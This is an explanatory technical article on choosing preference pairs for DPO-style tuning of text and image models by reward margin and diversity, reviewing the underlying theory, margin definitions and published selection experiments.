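# Diversity and reward margin as criteria for selecting preference pairs when tuning generative models

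## Preference pairs, reward margins and the selection problem

Preference tuning is a late stage in training generative models, which produce text or images on request. The model can already write fluent text or make plausible pictures, and its developers want to shift it towards outputs that people like better. They usually train it on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two outputs for that prompt, and a label that marks one output as better (the chosen output) and the other as worse (the rejected output). Public collections run from tens of thousands of pairs to more than a million, and some researchers train on only a small part of them. They select pairs based on diversity, meaning that the prompts cover varied content, and reward margin, the difference in quality between the two outputs of a pair. It is an empirical question whether varied pairs with large margins make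 a better training set than a small random sample or the whole collection, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines "margin".

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a typical text pair in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*. The prompt contains a short encyclopedia passage about Tabasco and asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The chosen output is 0, followed by a remark that Tabasco is a brand name and so not all hot sauce is Tabasco. The rejected output is just 1. The winner was picked by a reward model rather than a person. A reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, the reward. After some rescaling, the reward is 10.3 for the chosen output and 3.4 for the rejected one, so the margin is 6.9.

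Image pairs more often come from people. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web application in which a user writes a prompt, gets two images and either picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the process repeats until the user changes the prompt. The version in their experiments has 583,747 training examples but only 37,523 prompts, about 16 examples per prompt, so a carelessly chosen subset can easily repeat the same prompt many times. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows pairs from a later version of this collection. In a wide-margin pair for a prompt that begins "A cat knight", only one image contains a cat. In narrow-margin pairs, the two images usually differ only in style, and another user might well have picked the other one.

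### From margins to probabilities

The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that an annotator picks $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, 0.4 gives about 60%, 1.25 gives about 78%, and 3 gives about 95%. After that the curve is nearly flat, and going from 3 to 6 adds less than five percentage points. The same increase in margin therefore changes the probability much more when two outputs have similar rewards than when their rewards are far apart.

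The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any constant to all the rewards for a given prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged. A reward of 10.3 on the Tabasco prompt therefore cannot be compared with a reward of 10.3 on another prompt, but margins do not have this problem.

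The Bradley–Terry model makes the fairly crude assumption that a single reward function underlies everyone's choices. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, list this among the weak points of the standard method, because a model fitted to the pooled labels favours the majority and neglects minority views. A small margin can therefore mean either that everyone is nearly indifferent or that two groups of annotators have strong opposing preferences that cancel out.

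### The DPO loss

Most of the selection experiments tune their models with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a close relative. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the pairs by maximizing the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the labels. Then they use reinforcement learning to push the generative model towards outputs with high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that this penalized problem has a known solution. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to output $y$, the best model for reward $r$ is

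$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible outputs. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

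The troublesome term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out as soon as one subtracts the reward of one output from the reward of the other. Put the difference into Bradley–Terry, ask for the model that makes the observed labels most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \ell_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

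Here $y_w$ is the chosen output, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta$ the model being trained. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs. The logarithm $\ell_\theta(y)$ measures how much more or less likely an output has become since training began, and $\beta$ converts that change into units of reward. The loss falls when the chosen output becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

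Before training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and every pair starts at 50%. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen output and halved that of the rejected one. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times (0.69 + 0.69)$, or about 0.14, which gives roughly 53%. For the expression to reach 3, the two logarithms have to be 30 apart. Small changes per token (a word or piece of a word) can add up to that difference, because the probability of a text is a product over all its tokens and an answer can have hundreds of them.

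The gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the current value of the expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss. The weight starts at 0.5, falls to about 0.05 once $m$ reaches 3, and rises to about 0.95 if $m$ is −3, so pairs that the model orders wrongly dominate the updates. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate.

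The loss does not include how strongly the annotator preferred one output to the other. The label only determines which output is $y_w$, so the loss treats a pair that differs in whether a cat is present the same way as a pair that differs in painting style. A reward model can supply this missing information, which is the reason for selecting pairs by margin.

Images need one change. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise over many steps, and the probability of the finished picture is intractable because it involves all of those steps. Diffusion-DPO gets round this with an upper bound on the loss over the whole sequence (by Jensen's inequality) and then, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes it, puts standard denoising errors in place of the log-probabilities. In the form that Yang and colleagues give, slightly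 condensed, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\, T\, \omega(\lambda_t)\,\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big).$$

$T$ is the number of denoising steps and $\omega(\lambda_t)$ is a weight, typically constant. The procedure adds random noise to both images at a random step $t$. The term $e^w_\theta$ is the tuned model's squared error in predicting the noise in the chosen image, and $e^w_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's error on the same noisy image. The terms with $l$ are the corresponding errors for the rejected image. The loss falls when the tuned model improves more on the chosen image than on the rejected one. The bracket changes with every draw of noise, so a stable value for one image pair requires averaging over many draws.

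### Two margins for one pair

There are two ways to put a number on how far apart a pair is. The proxy margin comes from a separate, trained reward model $r_\phi$:

$$m_{\text{proxy}} = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l).$$

The implicit margin is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, with $\ell_\theta$ again the logarithm of the tuned model's probability divided by the reference model's:

$$m_{\text{implicit}} = \beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)].$$

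The proxy margin changes only if the reward model is replaced. The implicit margin depends on the model being tuned and changes during training. Before training it is zero for every pair, so it can't be used to sort a collection in advance. Researchers have worked around this in two ways. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, first run DPO on a small model with a randomly chosen seed set and compare its probabilities before and after. They found that implicit margins from language models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlate strongly, so a smaller model can be used in place of a larger one. Huang and colleagues instead use the reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, in which the reward is the average log-probability per token times a constant. Strictly, this is a different quantity, because it measures how likely each answer is under the model,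 not how preference training has changed that likelihood.

Huang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues define their margins as absolute values, while Deng and colleagues keep the sign and exclude pairs with a negative margin. If the same reward model labels the pairs and computes the proxy margin, the choice doesn't affect that margin, because the chosen output has the higher reward by construction. With human labels the choice matters, because an absolute value gives a high score to a pair even when the reward model strongly prefers the output the annotator rejected.

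The proxy margin (6.9) and the SimPO-style implicit reward margin (6.3) roughly agree on the Tabasco pair, but they have opposite signs on another pair in Huang and colleagues. The prompt for that pair is a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, with an instruction to reply "No answer" if the accompanying text does not contain the answer. It does not, so "No answer" is correct. The reward model gave a wrong answer the higher reward, with a margin of +6.2, while the language model's implicit margin was −5.5, in favour of the correct output. A rule that keeps the pairs with the widest proxy margins would therefore keep this mislabelled pair, while a rule that keeps pairs with implicit margins near zero would exclude it.

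Huang and colleagues chose that example to illustrate a point, so it does not show which margin is right more often. There is stronger evidence that the two margins often disagree. On UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of text pairs, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between proxy and implicit margins. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had proxy margins across the whole range, including some that were strongly negative. Proxy margins also vary with the reward model used to compute them. Deng and colleagues took the pairs that one strong reward model had separated most widely and scored them with a second model of similar standing, which rated many of them as ambiguous.

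### What a margin of 3 means

The percentages given earlier, such as 60% for a margin of 0.4, hold only if the rewards are in Bradley–Terry units, and reward models do not reliably return rewards in those units. Multiplying every reward by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing how the model ranks outputs.

It is easy to get the wrong probability from a margin in PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, because the result depends on how the scores are scaled. The model turns the prompt and the image into vectors, takes their inner product and multiplies it by a learned temperature. Training fits the scores to users' choices through a softmax, which for two images is equivalent to Bradley–Terry. Yang and colleagues display PickScore values multiplied by 100, which puts them around 21, and in an appendix they divide the raw scores by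 0.01 before converting them into probabilities. On that conversion, a displayed margin of 1.25 means a 78% probability that the higher-scoring image is preferred. The raw margin for the same pair is 0.0125, which gives 50.3% if put into the formula without rescaling.

Researchers working on text usually rescale margins statistically. Huang and colleagues divide each kind of margin by its standard deviation over the collection before comparing the two. Deng and colleagues cut off extreme values and map what remains linearly onto the range from 0 to 1, with end points that they tune. Both methods make margins comparable with each other, but neither relates them to how often people choose one output over the other. That requires held-out pairs with human choices. One can use these to fit a factor $a$ so that $\sigma(a \cdot m)$, where $m$ is the margin, matches the observed frequencies, and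 then check the predictions. For example, among pairs with a predicted probability of 78%, about 78% of the choices should have gone to the output with the higher reward.

Rescaling the proxy margin does not affect a rule that only sorts pairs by margin and keeps the top $K$, because the order of the pairs stays the same. It matters when a rule uses a fixed cutoff, selects intermediate margins, or adds the margin to a diversity score, in which case the margin's units determine which of the two dominates.

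There is also a limit to how well calibrated a proxy margin can be. PickScore agreed with users on 70.5% of held-out image pairs, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 68.0% for human experts who had not written the prompts. The measure gives half credit when only the prediction or only the label is a tie. PickScore's result is good for a reward model, but even the sign of the proxy margin is still wrong on many pairs.

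### Choosing K pairs from N

Given $N$ pairs and a budget of $K$, the selection problem is to find the $K$ pairs that yield the best model after tuning. Budgets vary widely. Yang and colleagues keep 5,000 of about 850,000 image pairs. For text, Deng and colleagues keep 10% of UltraFeedback, and Huang and colleagues keep 40% of a variant of it, or about 24,000 pairs. Nobody can solve the problem exactly, because every candidate subset would need its own training run. In practice, selection methods score each pair and keep the highest-scoring ones. This suits margins, which are defined for a single pair, better than diversity, which depends on the whole set. For example, if two pairs have near-identical prompts, either may be worth keeping, but probably not both.

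Preference pairs can be selected before or after labelling. Selecting before labelling means choosing which prompts, each with two outputs not yet compared, to send to annotators, which reduces the amount of annotation needed. Selecting after labelling means choosing which labelled pairs to train on. This saves computing time (Yang and colleagues estimate that tuning SDXL, a large open image model, on the full collection takes about 1,760 GPU-hours) and can remove pairs with doubtful labels.

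The best rule for choosing which pairs to label may differ from the best rule for selecting pairs that are already labelled. If a pair has a calibrated margin of 3, a decent reward model can predict the verdict with 95% confidence, so paying a person to label it adds little information. Once the label has been paid for, that same confidence is a reason to trust it. With a margin of 0.4, the verdict is hard to predict beforehand and hard to rely on afterwards. An argument for wide margins in a finished collection therefore does not necessarily apply to buying new labels, or vice versa. The experiments by Yang, Huang and Deng and their colleagues all concern selection after labelling, or something close to it.

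Labels from a reward model blur the line between constructing preference pairs and selecting them. In several popular variants of UltraFeedback, the builders sampled five answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model and kept the best and the worst as the pair. Labelling this way costs almost nothing, and the construction already picks the widest margin among each prompt's five answers. A further margin filter therefore chooses among pairs already selected by margin.

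### Baselines and yardsticks

A selection rule has two baselines to beat: a random subset of the same size $K$, and training on all $N$ pairs. The random subset is the stricter test of the rule itself, because everything except the choice of pairs can stay the same. A careful comparison uses several random subsets, since one is only a single draw. Comparing with full-data training shows whether selection reduces quality, which is the practical question, but the result is harder to interpret. A run on 5,000 pairs and a run on 850,000 rarely have the same number of steps, learning rate and batch size, and any of these can change the result. If the selected subset and a random subset both beat the full data, this shows only that the full run was wasteful or badly tuned.

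Researchers usually evaluate image models by their average reward-model score over a set of test prompts. There is decent evidence for using PickScore this way. When Kirstain and colleagues compared image models on everyday captions, PickScore's evaluations had a correlation of 0.917 with human judgments, against −0.900 for FID, the older standard measure of realism. But if PickScore is used both to select training pairs by margin and to evaluate the result, some of the gain may be a better fit to PickScore's quirks. Evaluating with a second reward model helps somewhat, though it may share those quirks.

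The common benchmark for text is AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers and also judges them against the tested model's answers. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that answer length distorts this figure badly. The baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when they asked it for concise answers and 64.3% when they asked for detailed ones. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, as if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the same change of prompt moves the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the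 rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, rises from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is essential for pair selection, because a rule that happens to favour pairs in which the longer answer won will produce a wordier model, and the extra length will inflate its raw win rate.

Even the corrected figure is too imprecise to settle small differences. With 805 instructions and a win rate near 50%, sampling error alone is up to about 1.8 points, so a lead of one or two points in a single run is weak evidence.

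Human votes are the most direct measure and the scarcest. Yang and colleagues, for example, used 400 prompts with three annotators per prompt, and asked separately about overall quality, the look of the image and its match to the prompt. Because these votes do not depend on the reward model that selected the pairs, they are the best available check on the circularity in the image scores.

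## The case for keeping pairs with large margins

One argument for keeping pairs with large margins is that their labels are more reliable. Annotators make mistakes and disagree with each other, and they are more likely to prefer the worse output when the two are nearly equal in quality. Training on a reversed label pushes the model towards the worse output. Dropping pairs with small margins should therefore improve the model, even though it leaves less training data. Not everyone accepts this. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), for example, favours pairs with small implicit margins.

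Under the Bradley–Terry model, pairs with larger true reward margins are less likely to have flipped labels, meaning that the annotator picked the output with the lower true reward. At the start of DPO training, a flipped pair pushes the model as hard as a correct one, but in the opposite direction. Of 100 pairs with a true margin of 0.4, about 40 are flipped, so the net push equals that of about 20 correct pairs. Of 100 pairs with a margin of 3, only about 5 are flipped, and the net push equals that of about 90 correct pairs.

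The final step is weaker. A net push of 20 is still in the right direction, so close pairs are less useful than clear ones but not harmful on average. This is a good reason to prefer large margins when the budget $K$ is fixed, but not a reason to expect training on a few clear pairs to beat training on all the pairs.

The label flips that Bradley–Terry predicts also balance out. Suppose the correct margin for some type of pair is 3, and the model has learned it. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of about 0.05 and a flipped one about 0.95, so one flipped pair has as much effect as about 20 correct ones. But there are also about 20 correct pairs for every flipped one, so the effects cancel and the learned margin stays at 3. Close pairs do real damage only if the labels contain more noise than Bradley–Terry allows for, or if the model memorizes individual flipped labels instead of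 averaging over them.

### How extra noise shrinks the reward

Deng and colleagues base their theory on extra noise in the labeling. They assume that the true reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), \omega^* \rangle$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features and $\omega^*$ holds their true weights. The labeler responds to $m + \zeta$ instead of the true margin $m$, where the error $\zeta$ might come from a careless person or a faulty reward model. The labeler then prefers the better output with a probability equal to the average of $\sigma(m+\zeta)$ over all possible errors.

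For positive margins, the logistic curve flattens as it rises, so an error that lowers the margin changes the probability more than an equal error that raises it. By Jensen's inequality, the average probability is therefore below $\sigma(m)$, at least while the errors are small compared with the margin. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the error is either +1.5 or −1.5, with equal probability. Without the error, the better output wins 88% of the time. With the error, it wins 97% or 62% of the time, which averages to about 80% and corresponds to a margin of only 1.37. A model that fits these labels will learn weights that are too close to zero, which Deng and colleagues call parameter shrinkage. If the noise is unlimited, the labels are coin flips and no weights fit them better than $\omega = 0$.

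Selecting pairs by margin causes parameter inflation, which offsets the shrinkage, for two reasons. At large margins, an error rarely changes which output wins. Selection also uses the noisy margin $m+\zeta$, so the pairs with the highest values tend to have positive errors and look clearer than they are. The learned weights can also grow too large. If some set of weights orders every selected pair correctly, scaling those weights up keeps lowering the loss, and only regularization or early stopping limits their growth.

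This theory supports the rule less firmly than it appears to. Nothing guarantees that the two errors cancel, and the derivation gives no cutoff at which they would. If noise shrank every margin by the same factor, the model would still rank outputs the same way but would stay closer to the reference model, as if the developer had chosen a larger $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ would fix that without discarding any data. The argument is stronger if the shrinkage is uneven. With the same error of ±1.5, a margin of 4 shrinks by about 20% but a margin of 0.4 shrinks by about 40%, and no single value of $\beta$ can correct both.

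### One label in place of many votes

A different derivation leads to a similar rule without any flipped labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the fact that most collections have one label per pair. If many people judged a pair, a share $p$ of them would prefer the chosen output, and the ideal loss would weight the two possible orderings by $p$ and $1-p$. With a single label the weights are 1 and 0, so a pair that splits annotators 60 to 40 enters training as if everyone had agreed. Collecting enough labels to fix this would be expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that, for $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, estimating $p$ to within 10 percentage points would take between 28 and 97 labels per pair, depending on the confidence required.

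They then measure the gap between the ideal loss and the actual one. If $\sigma$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the observed label, the gap for one pair is

$$p\log\sigma + (1-p)\log(1-\sigma) - \log\sigma = -(1-p)\,\log\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}.$$

Squaring this and averaging over the pairs, they arrive at

$$\text{MSE} = \big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}\,p)^2\big]\cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\Big)^2\Big].$$

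The first factor is small when $p$ is high on average and varies little from pair to pair. Lin and colleagues conclude that one should keep pairs whose margins are large and similar to each other.

The second formula is flawed because it replaces the average of a product with a product of averages, which is valid only if $p$ and the logarithm vary independently. They don't, because the logarithm is the model's own margin $m$, and Lin and colleagues estimate $p$ from it as $\sigma(m)$. The gap for a single pair then has size $m\,(1-\sigma(m))$. This is zero for a tied pair, peaks at 0.28 at a margin of about 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at a margin of 3, so by this measure the most harmful pairs are those with middling margins, not the closest ones.

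The conclusion holds if one compares gradients instead of losses. The upward gradient on the model's margin is $1-\sigma$ with a single label and would be $p-\sigma$ with the full set of votes. The difference is $1-p$, which shrinks steadily as the margin grows. A single label therefore misdirects training most when the outputs are close, as Lin and colleagues claim.

### Selecting text pairs by margin

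BeeS, the selection method in *Less is More*, combines a proxy margin and an implicit margin. The proxy margin comes from Skywork-Reward, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The implicit margin comes from a language model with 3 billion parameters and a seed set of 2,000 pairs. BeeS treats each margin, once rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the probability that the label is right. If the two probabilities are $q_1$ and $q_2$, the combined value is

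$$q = \frac{q_1 q_2}{q_1 q_2 + (1-q_1)(1-q_2)}.$$

BeeS keeps the pairs with the highest combined probability $q$. Two probabilities of 0.8 combine to 0.94, while 0.8 and 0.2 combine to 0.5. A margin of −2 or lower counts as a probability of zero, so one such margin is normally enough to exclude a pair.

Deng and colleagues first tested selection rules on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 2,000 pairs per rule. They used three collections: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), HH (Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness) and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 judged the results on 400 prompts each for TL;DR and HH. For UltraFeedback, the prompts were the AlpacaEval instructions and the opponent was an older, weaker model. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

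| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2,000 | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest proxy margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Proxy margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative proxy margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
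| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full data | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

The results for negative margins are good evidence that wrong labels do harm. On UltraFeedback, a model trained on the pairs where the reward model scored the rejected response furthest above the chosen one won 26% of the time, compared with 83% for a model trained on random pairs. Pairs with margins near zero also did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, though by much less. This is consistent with close pairs containing some signal, but less of it.

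Neither margin is reliable alone. Selecting pairs with the largest proxy margins did no better than random selection on HH, and selecting those with the largest implicit margins did far worse than random on TL;DR. BeeS, which combines the two margins, did well on all three datasets, and this consistency is the best argument for combining them. The comparison with full-data training is harder to interpret, because on TL;DR training on the full dataset scored ten points lower than training on a random sample of about 2% of it. Something other than the choice of pairs, such as the training settings, probably lowered the full run's score.

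The main result of *Less is More* comes from larger models and the newer AlpacaEval 2. Deng and colleagues trained on about 6,000 pairs, 10% of UltraFeedback or a variant of it, and report gains of 3 to 8 points over training on all the pairs. That range roughly matches the larger of the gains in each model's two win rates. For Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose by 8.0 points but the raw win rate by only 1.8. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the raw win rate rose by 2.9 points and the length-controlled one by 0.2. In the four experiments with Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate rose by 1.4 to 4.1 points.

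In the same four experiments, BeeS has a clearer lead over a random baseline of equal size, at 4.9 to 10.1 points on the length-controlled win rate. Most of these leads are too large to attribute to sampling error. But much of the gain comes from selecting by any sensible margin, since BeeS beat selection by implicit margin alone by only 0.2 and 0.3 points on original UltraFeedback.

Deng and colleagues also observed the runaway effect described in their theory. When they lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, training on 3,000 BeeS pairs worked as well as training on a full collection 20 times that size. But at the same $\beta$, models trained on the 6,000 pairs with the largest proxy or implicit margins sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates dropped by more than 10 points.

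Lin and colleagues tested their rule mainly on reward models. They trained a first reward model on about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF (the same Anthropic dialogues) and used it to compute an absolute proxy margin for every pair. They kept the top 40% to 90% of pairs, trained a new reward model on them, and used that model for reinforcement learning. They repeated the procedure with random subsets. They also ran one set of experiments with DPO, selecting pairs by absolute implicit margin. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the chosen outputs in the test set. The table shows the best win rate for each kind of subset and the share of pairs kept.

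| Model and training | Full data | Best random subset | Best large-margin subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral-7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8 | 62.2 (90%) | 73.6 (60%) |

Picking the best of several subsets after seeing the test results inflates the scores of both kinds of subset about equally, and the large-margin subsets still lead by 6 to 11 points. Overall, performance fell when Lin and colleagues kept less than 50% to 60% of the pairs. They suspect that a reward model trained on very uniform pairs learns an oversimplified version of what people prefer. If so, a margin filter does some harm by reducing variety, and the harm grows as the filter gets stricter.

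On held-out pairs, reward models trained on large margins picked the right output about as often as those trained on random subsets, so the improvement did not come from greater accuracy. Their "calibrated accuracy", the accuracy one would expect from the model's own probabilities, did rise. The models had become more confident, as parameter inflation would make them.

Two other text experiments also support keeping pairs with large margins. In *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO on 20,000 easy pairs from HH-RLHF reached an average reward of 1.907, slightly above the 1.859 for all 80,000 pairs, and hard pairs did worse than easy ones. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divides UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference in the ratings that a language model gave the two outputs, and takes 5,000 pairs from each. Under plain DPO, the group with the largest differences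 had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length control. The paper's case for small-margin pairs depends on changing how the model trains on them.

### The largest-margin test on images

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of margin size on image models in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*. They generated four images per prompt and scored them with ImageReward, a reward model for images. They then ran DPO separately on all six possible pairs, on only the pair with the largest margin, and on only the pair with the smallest. The largest-margin pairs gave the fastest progress and the best final model, the smallest-margin pairs gave the slowest progress, and using all pairs came out in between. They report the results as a graph, without final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

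The paper's own illustration shows why the result is ambiguous. It uses four images with rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The largest-margin pair is the first and last images, and the smallest-margin pair is the third and last. Switching from the largest-margin pair to the smallest reduces the margin from 0.85 to 0.02, but it also replaces an excellent chosen image with a poor one, so the test can't separate the effects of these two changes.

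Chen and colleagues' final method, Group Preference Optimization, keeps every image instead of filtering and weights each one by its standardized reward. This is the reward minus the average for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation. In the example, the weights are about 1.7 for the best image and −0.5, −0.6 and −0.6 for the others, so the small differences among the three poor images have little effect. In the same comparison, this method trained on all the data did better than DPO trained on the largest-margin pairs. At least here, close pairs did harm because they had the same weight as clear ones.

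### Difficult pairs and small models

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also recommend keeping the easy pairs, but they define difficulty by validation loss instead of margin. They split the collection in half, run DPO on one half, and compute the DPO loss for each pair in the other half. They then swap the halves and repeat the process three times with new splits. A pair is difficult if its average loss is high. The two definitions are related because the DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m_{\text{implicit}})$, so a low validation loss means a large positive implicit margin, computed by a model that has not trained on that pair. The results are direct evidence about implicit margins, but not about proxy margins.

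Difficulty in this sense is fairly stable. Gao and colleagues recorded the training step at which a model began to separate the two outputs reliably, for 300 test pairs and 40 runs across four models. The models learned the pairs in much the same order each time, and this order correlated with validation loss at 0.92 to 0.93.

Gao and colleagues then compared DPO on all pairs in random order with DPO on only the easiest 50% or 60%, using four models and two datasets. Training on the easy pairs gave better results in every comparison. Sorting them from easy to difficult made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs. In the final benchmark, training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. The figures for ordinary DPO came from an earlier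 paper, so differences in training may explain part of this gap.

They argue that difficult pairs require distinctions the model is too small to learn, not that the labels are noisy, and they support this with several tests. When they reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs, performance did not recover. That rules out the possibility that most of those labels were wrong, but not that they were random, because random labels are still random when reversed. A second test gives stronger evidence. When they reversed only the labels that a strong reward model considered mistaken, the length-controlled win rate rose by just 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama.

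The best share of pairs to keep also depended on model size, rising from 64% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. These percentages are rough, because Gao and colleagues read them off curves fitted to about ten runs per model. Still, whether a label is wrong does not depend on the size of the model trained on it, so label noise alone would not obviously move the best cutoff this much.

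In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assumed an oracle, a reward model that is correct by definition, so they could select pairs by their true margin without errors in a proxy affecting the result. They compared easy and hard pairs in reward-model training, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Easier pairs consistently worked better, particularly for smaller models, and training on the easiest 20% often matched or exceeded training on the full collection. The advantage persisted when they added noise to the reward estimates. This makes it unlikely that the gains in other experiments are just a side effect of a particular reward model. The effect of model size is also consistent with Gao and colleagues' explanation. However, pairs with large margins often also have good chosen outputs, and using an oracle doesn't separate the two effects.

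### Does the proxy margin track the true one?

Outside such a set-up nobody has an oracle, so a filter has to rely on a proxy. To test one, Lin and colleagues sorted 512 pairs from HH-RLHF into five groups by proxy margin and asked GPT-4 to judge each pair 12 times. In the group with the smallest margins, GPT-4 was unanimous on fewer than 40% of the pairs, and its agreement with the original human labels was below 50%. In the group with the largest margins, it was unanimous on more than half of the pairs, and its agreement with the human labels was 83%. Repeated answers from one model are not equivalent to the opinions of 12 people, but the check supports the central premise, since the labels in the bottom group look little better than chance.

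The reward model in that check had been trained on the same collection, and an off-the-shelf model can do worse. Deng and colleagues used Skywork-Reward, then the highest-ranked model of its size on a standard leaderboard, but on HH the pairs with the largest margins were no better than randomly chosen ones. They attributed this to kinds of dialogue that the reward model had not seen in training.

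Random errors in the proxy are tolerable, but systematic ones are more dangerous. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus for length, so that the proxy margin is the true margin plus a bias in favour of the longer output. Pairs with the largest proxy margins will then tend to have a large bias too. If the true margin and the bias are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the bias accounts for a quarter of the variance, then on average a quarter of a large proxy margin is bias, or 1.5 for a margin of 6. Selecting pairs with large margins doesn't reduce this share, and it favours pairs that teach the model to write at length. The theory in *Less is More* does not cover this case, because it treats the error as unrelated to the features of the outputs.

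If length bias caused the gains, they should be larger on the raw win rate than on the length-controlled one. In the four Llama-3-8B experiments by Deng and colleagues, selection by proxy margin alone beat random selection by 3.5 to 9.5 points with length control and by 0.7 to 9.1 points without it. The gain was larger with length control in all four, so length does not explain it. Their experiments with iterative DPO, in which the model generates new outputs before each round of training, are consistent with this. After three rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on BeeS selections had a length-controlled win rate of 48.5%, against 44.5% without selection, and its answers were slightly shorter.

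The results of Gao and colleagues look different. Their selection method raised the raw win rate by 16.4 points for Mistral-7B and 9.8 for Llama-3-8B. The length-controlled win rate rose by 12.0 and 6.7 points, so most of the improvement remains after the correction. They acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers and suggest that bias in the data is the cause. The method uses an implicit measure of difficulty, so avoiding a separate reward model does not prevent length bias.

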